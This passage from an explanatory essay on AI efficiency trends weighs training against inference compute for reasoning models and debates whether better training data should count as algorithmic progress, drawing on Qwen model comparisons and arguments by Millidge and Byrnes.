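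Suppose two models each use 10 billion parameters per token and perform equally well. The first took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and writes 1,000 tokens per answer, while the second took 10²³ FLOP and writes 10,000. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, the second model spends about 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP more on every answer. It saved 9 × 10²³ FLOP in training, so it uses less compute overall until each has written 5 billion answers.

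The more answers somebody needs, the less that saving matters. Scher cites a study in which language models developed working cyberattacks for about $24 each. At that price, the running cost would hardly deter an attacker who couldn't afford to train the model. For a service with hundreds of millions of users, the higher cost per answer could easily cancel the saving. Shah's objection was that training compute used to be a good stand-in for the cost of a capability, but with reasoning models it no longer is.

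Longer answers don't always take more computation, though. On the index, Scher's small Qwen3 model wrote far more tokens than Qwen2.5-72B but needed only around 30% as many operations by this rough count, because it uses so few parameters for each token.

The bias is largest when a comparison includes Qwen3, but it may start with Qwen2.5. Alibaba raised the maximum answer length from about 2,000 tokens in Qwen2 to 8,000 in Qwen2.5, and trained the newer models on step-by-step mathematical solutions. Analysts can limit the bias by giving every model the same token allowance or by comparing base models.

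Qwen2.5's uncounted training after the main run included two passes through just over a million worked examples, each at most about 33,000 tokens long. That is roughly 66 billion tokens at most, under 0.4% of the main run. This total excludes reinforcement learning, which can take much more compute in later reasoning models.

### Is better data a bias?

Beren Millidge argues that most of what people call algorithmic progress is progress in data. He notes that Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training method as Llama 2 but performs far better, and attributes almost all of the difference to larger datasets that match the skills people test. He compares this to the Flynn effect, the 20th-century rise in human IQ scores, and gives the analogy of two children taking an exam, one who has prepared since birth and one who hasn't prepared at all.

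He also cites spending on training data. Two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, each had revenue of around $1 billion, which he thinks came mostly from AI developers. Those developers pay doctors and other specialists to write questions, answers and explanations. This evidence shows that developers value the data, but it doesn't measure how much training compute the data saves.

Comparing Qwen2 with Qwen2.5 provides a partial test. Their dense models share the same basic architecture, so most of any improvement at equal compute should come from data or training choices. Lifland found little improvement over the three months between the releases, and correcting for overtraining raises the estimate only modestly. One round of better filtering and synthetic text therefore didn't produce an obvious large gain on general tests, although it may have helped more in mathematics.

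Byrnes tries to separate the sources of progress over a longer period. He estimates that improvements to the core learning algorithm since 2018, other than the Transformer itself and the Chinchilla correction, have raised efficiency by less than a factor of 10, or about 30% a year. He treats longer inputs, faster code, better data and new kinds of training separately.

As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a recent open project that matches GPT-2's performance for about $73. Training GPT-2 in 2019 cost around $43,000, so the cost has fallen by a factor of about 600 in seven years. He suggests this factor could be the product of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from faster code and 8× from better data.

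Only the learning algorithms and data clearly reduce the number of operations. Together they give a 40× reduction, or 1.7× a year, and data accounts for slightly more than half of that on a logarithmic scale. But Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account was plausible and didn't measure them, and he says he has no experience training language models.

Commenters objected that Byrnes relied on experiments covering only a handful of algorithmic changes, when developers had introduced more than 40. One commenter said that Muon, a newer method for adjusting a model's parameters, saves about a factor of 2 by itself. Byrnes raised his estimate for learning algorithms from 3–5× to about 10×.

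He was less persuaded by the example of DeepMind's unusually efficient Gopher models. He replied that Gopher's training data contained about 20 times as much text from books and much more news. That is a plausible explanation, but nobody has tested it, and DeepMind may also have had better training methods.

Text-prediction error and exam scores also depend on different data. Practice questions, for example, can greatly improve exam scores while hardly changing how well a model predicts ordinary web pages. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, and the earlier estimate they were trying to explain, measured prediction error. Some readers nevertheless took the small factor they left unexplained to mean that data contributed little. One of the researchers replied that they had never claimed data explained that factor, or improvements in capability more generally.

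Millidge proposes a direct experiment: train models with a 2022 recipe and a 2025 recipe, each on 2022 data and on 2025 data, using the same compute every time. He expects the data to matter far more than the recipe.

Even that experiment might not give a single answer. Suppose the new recipe saves a factor of 2 with the old data, the new data saves a factor of 5 with the old recipe, and together they save a factor of 20. The recipe then saves a factor of 2 or 4, depending on the data. This kind of interaction seems likely for reasoning models, because the problem sets used in reinforcement learning are of little use without a method that can learn from them. Synthetic text is just as hard to classify as data or algorithm, since better algorithms produce it.

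Whether better training data biases the yearly rate depends mostly on how algorithmic progress is defined. Under the usual definition, which counts savings from better data, a family that improves through better text is becoming more efficient. Better data biases the rate when it raises test scores without improving the abilities the tests are supposed to measure, or when the analyst claims to measure only architectures and training methods.

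The distinction also matters for forecasts, because if most progress comes from data, future progress depends partly on how quickly developers can produce more of it. Millidge sees the need for so many expert-written examples as a reason to expect slower progress towards general AI. A commenter replied that companies could keep building training data for one valuable skill after another, and increasingly use AI to do it. We can't tell from past trends in Qwen's efficiency which of them is right.
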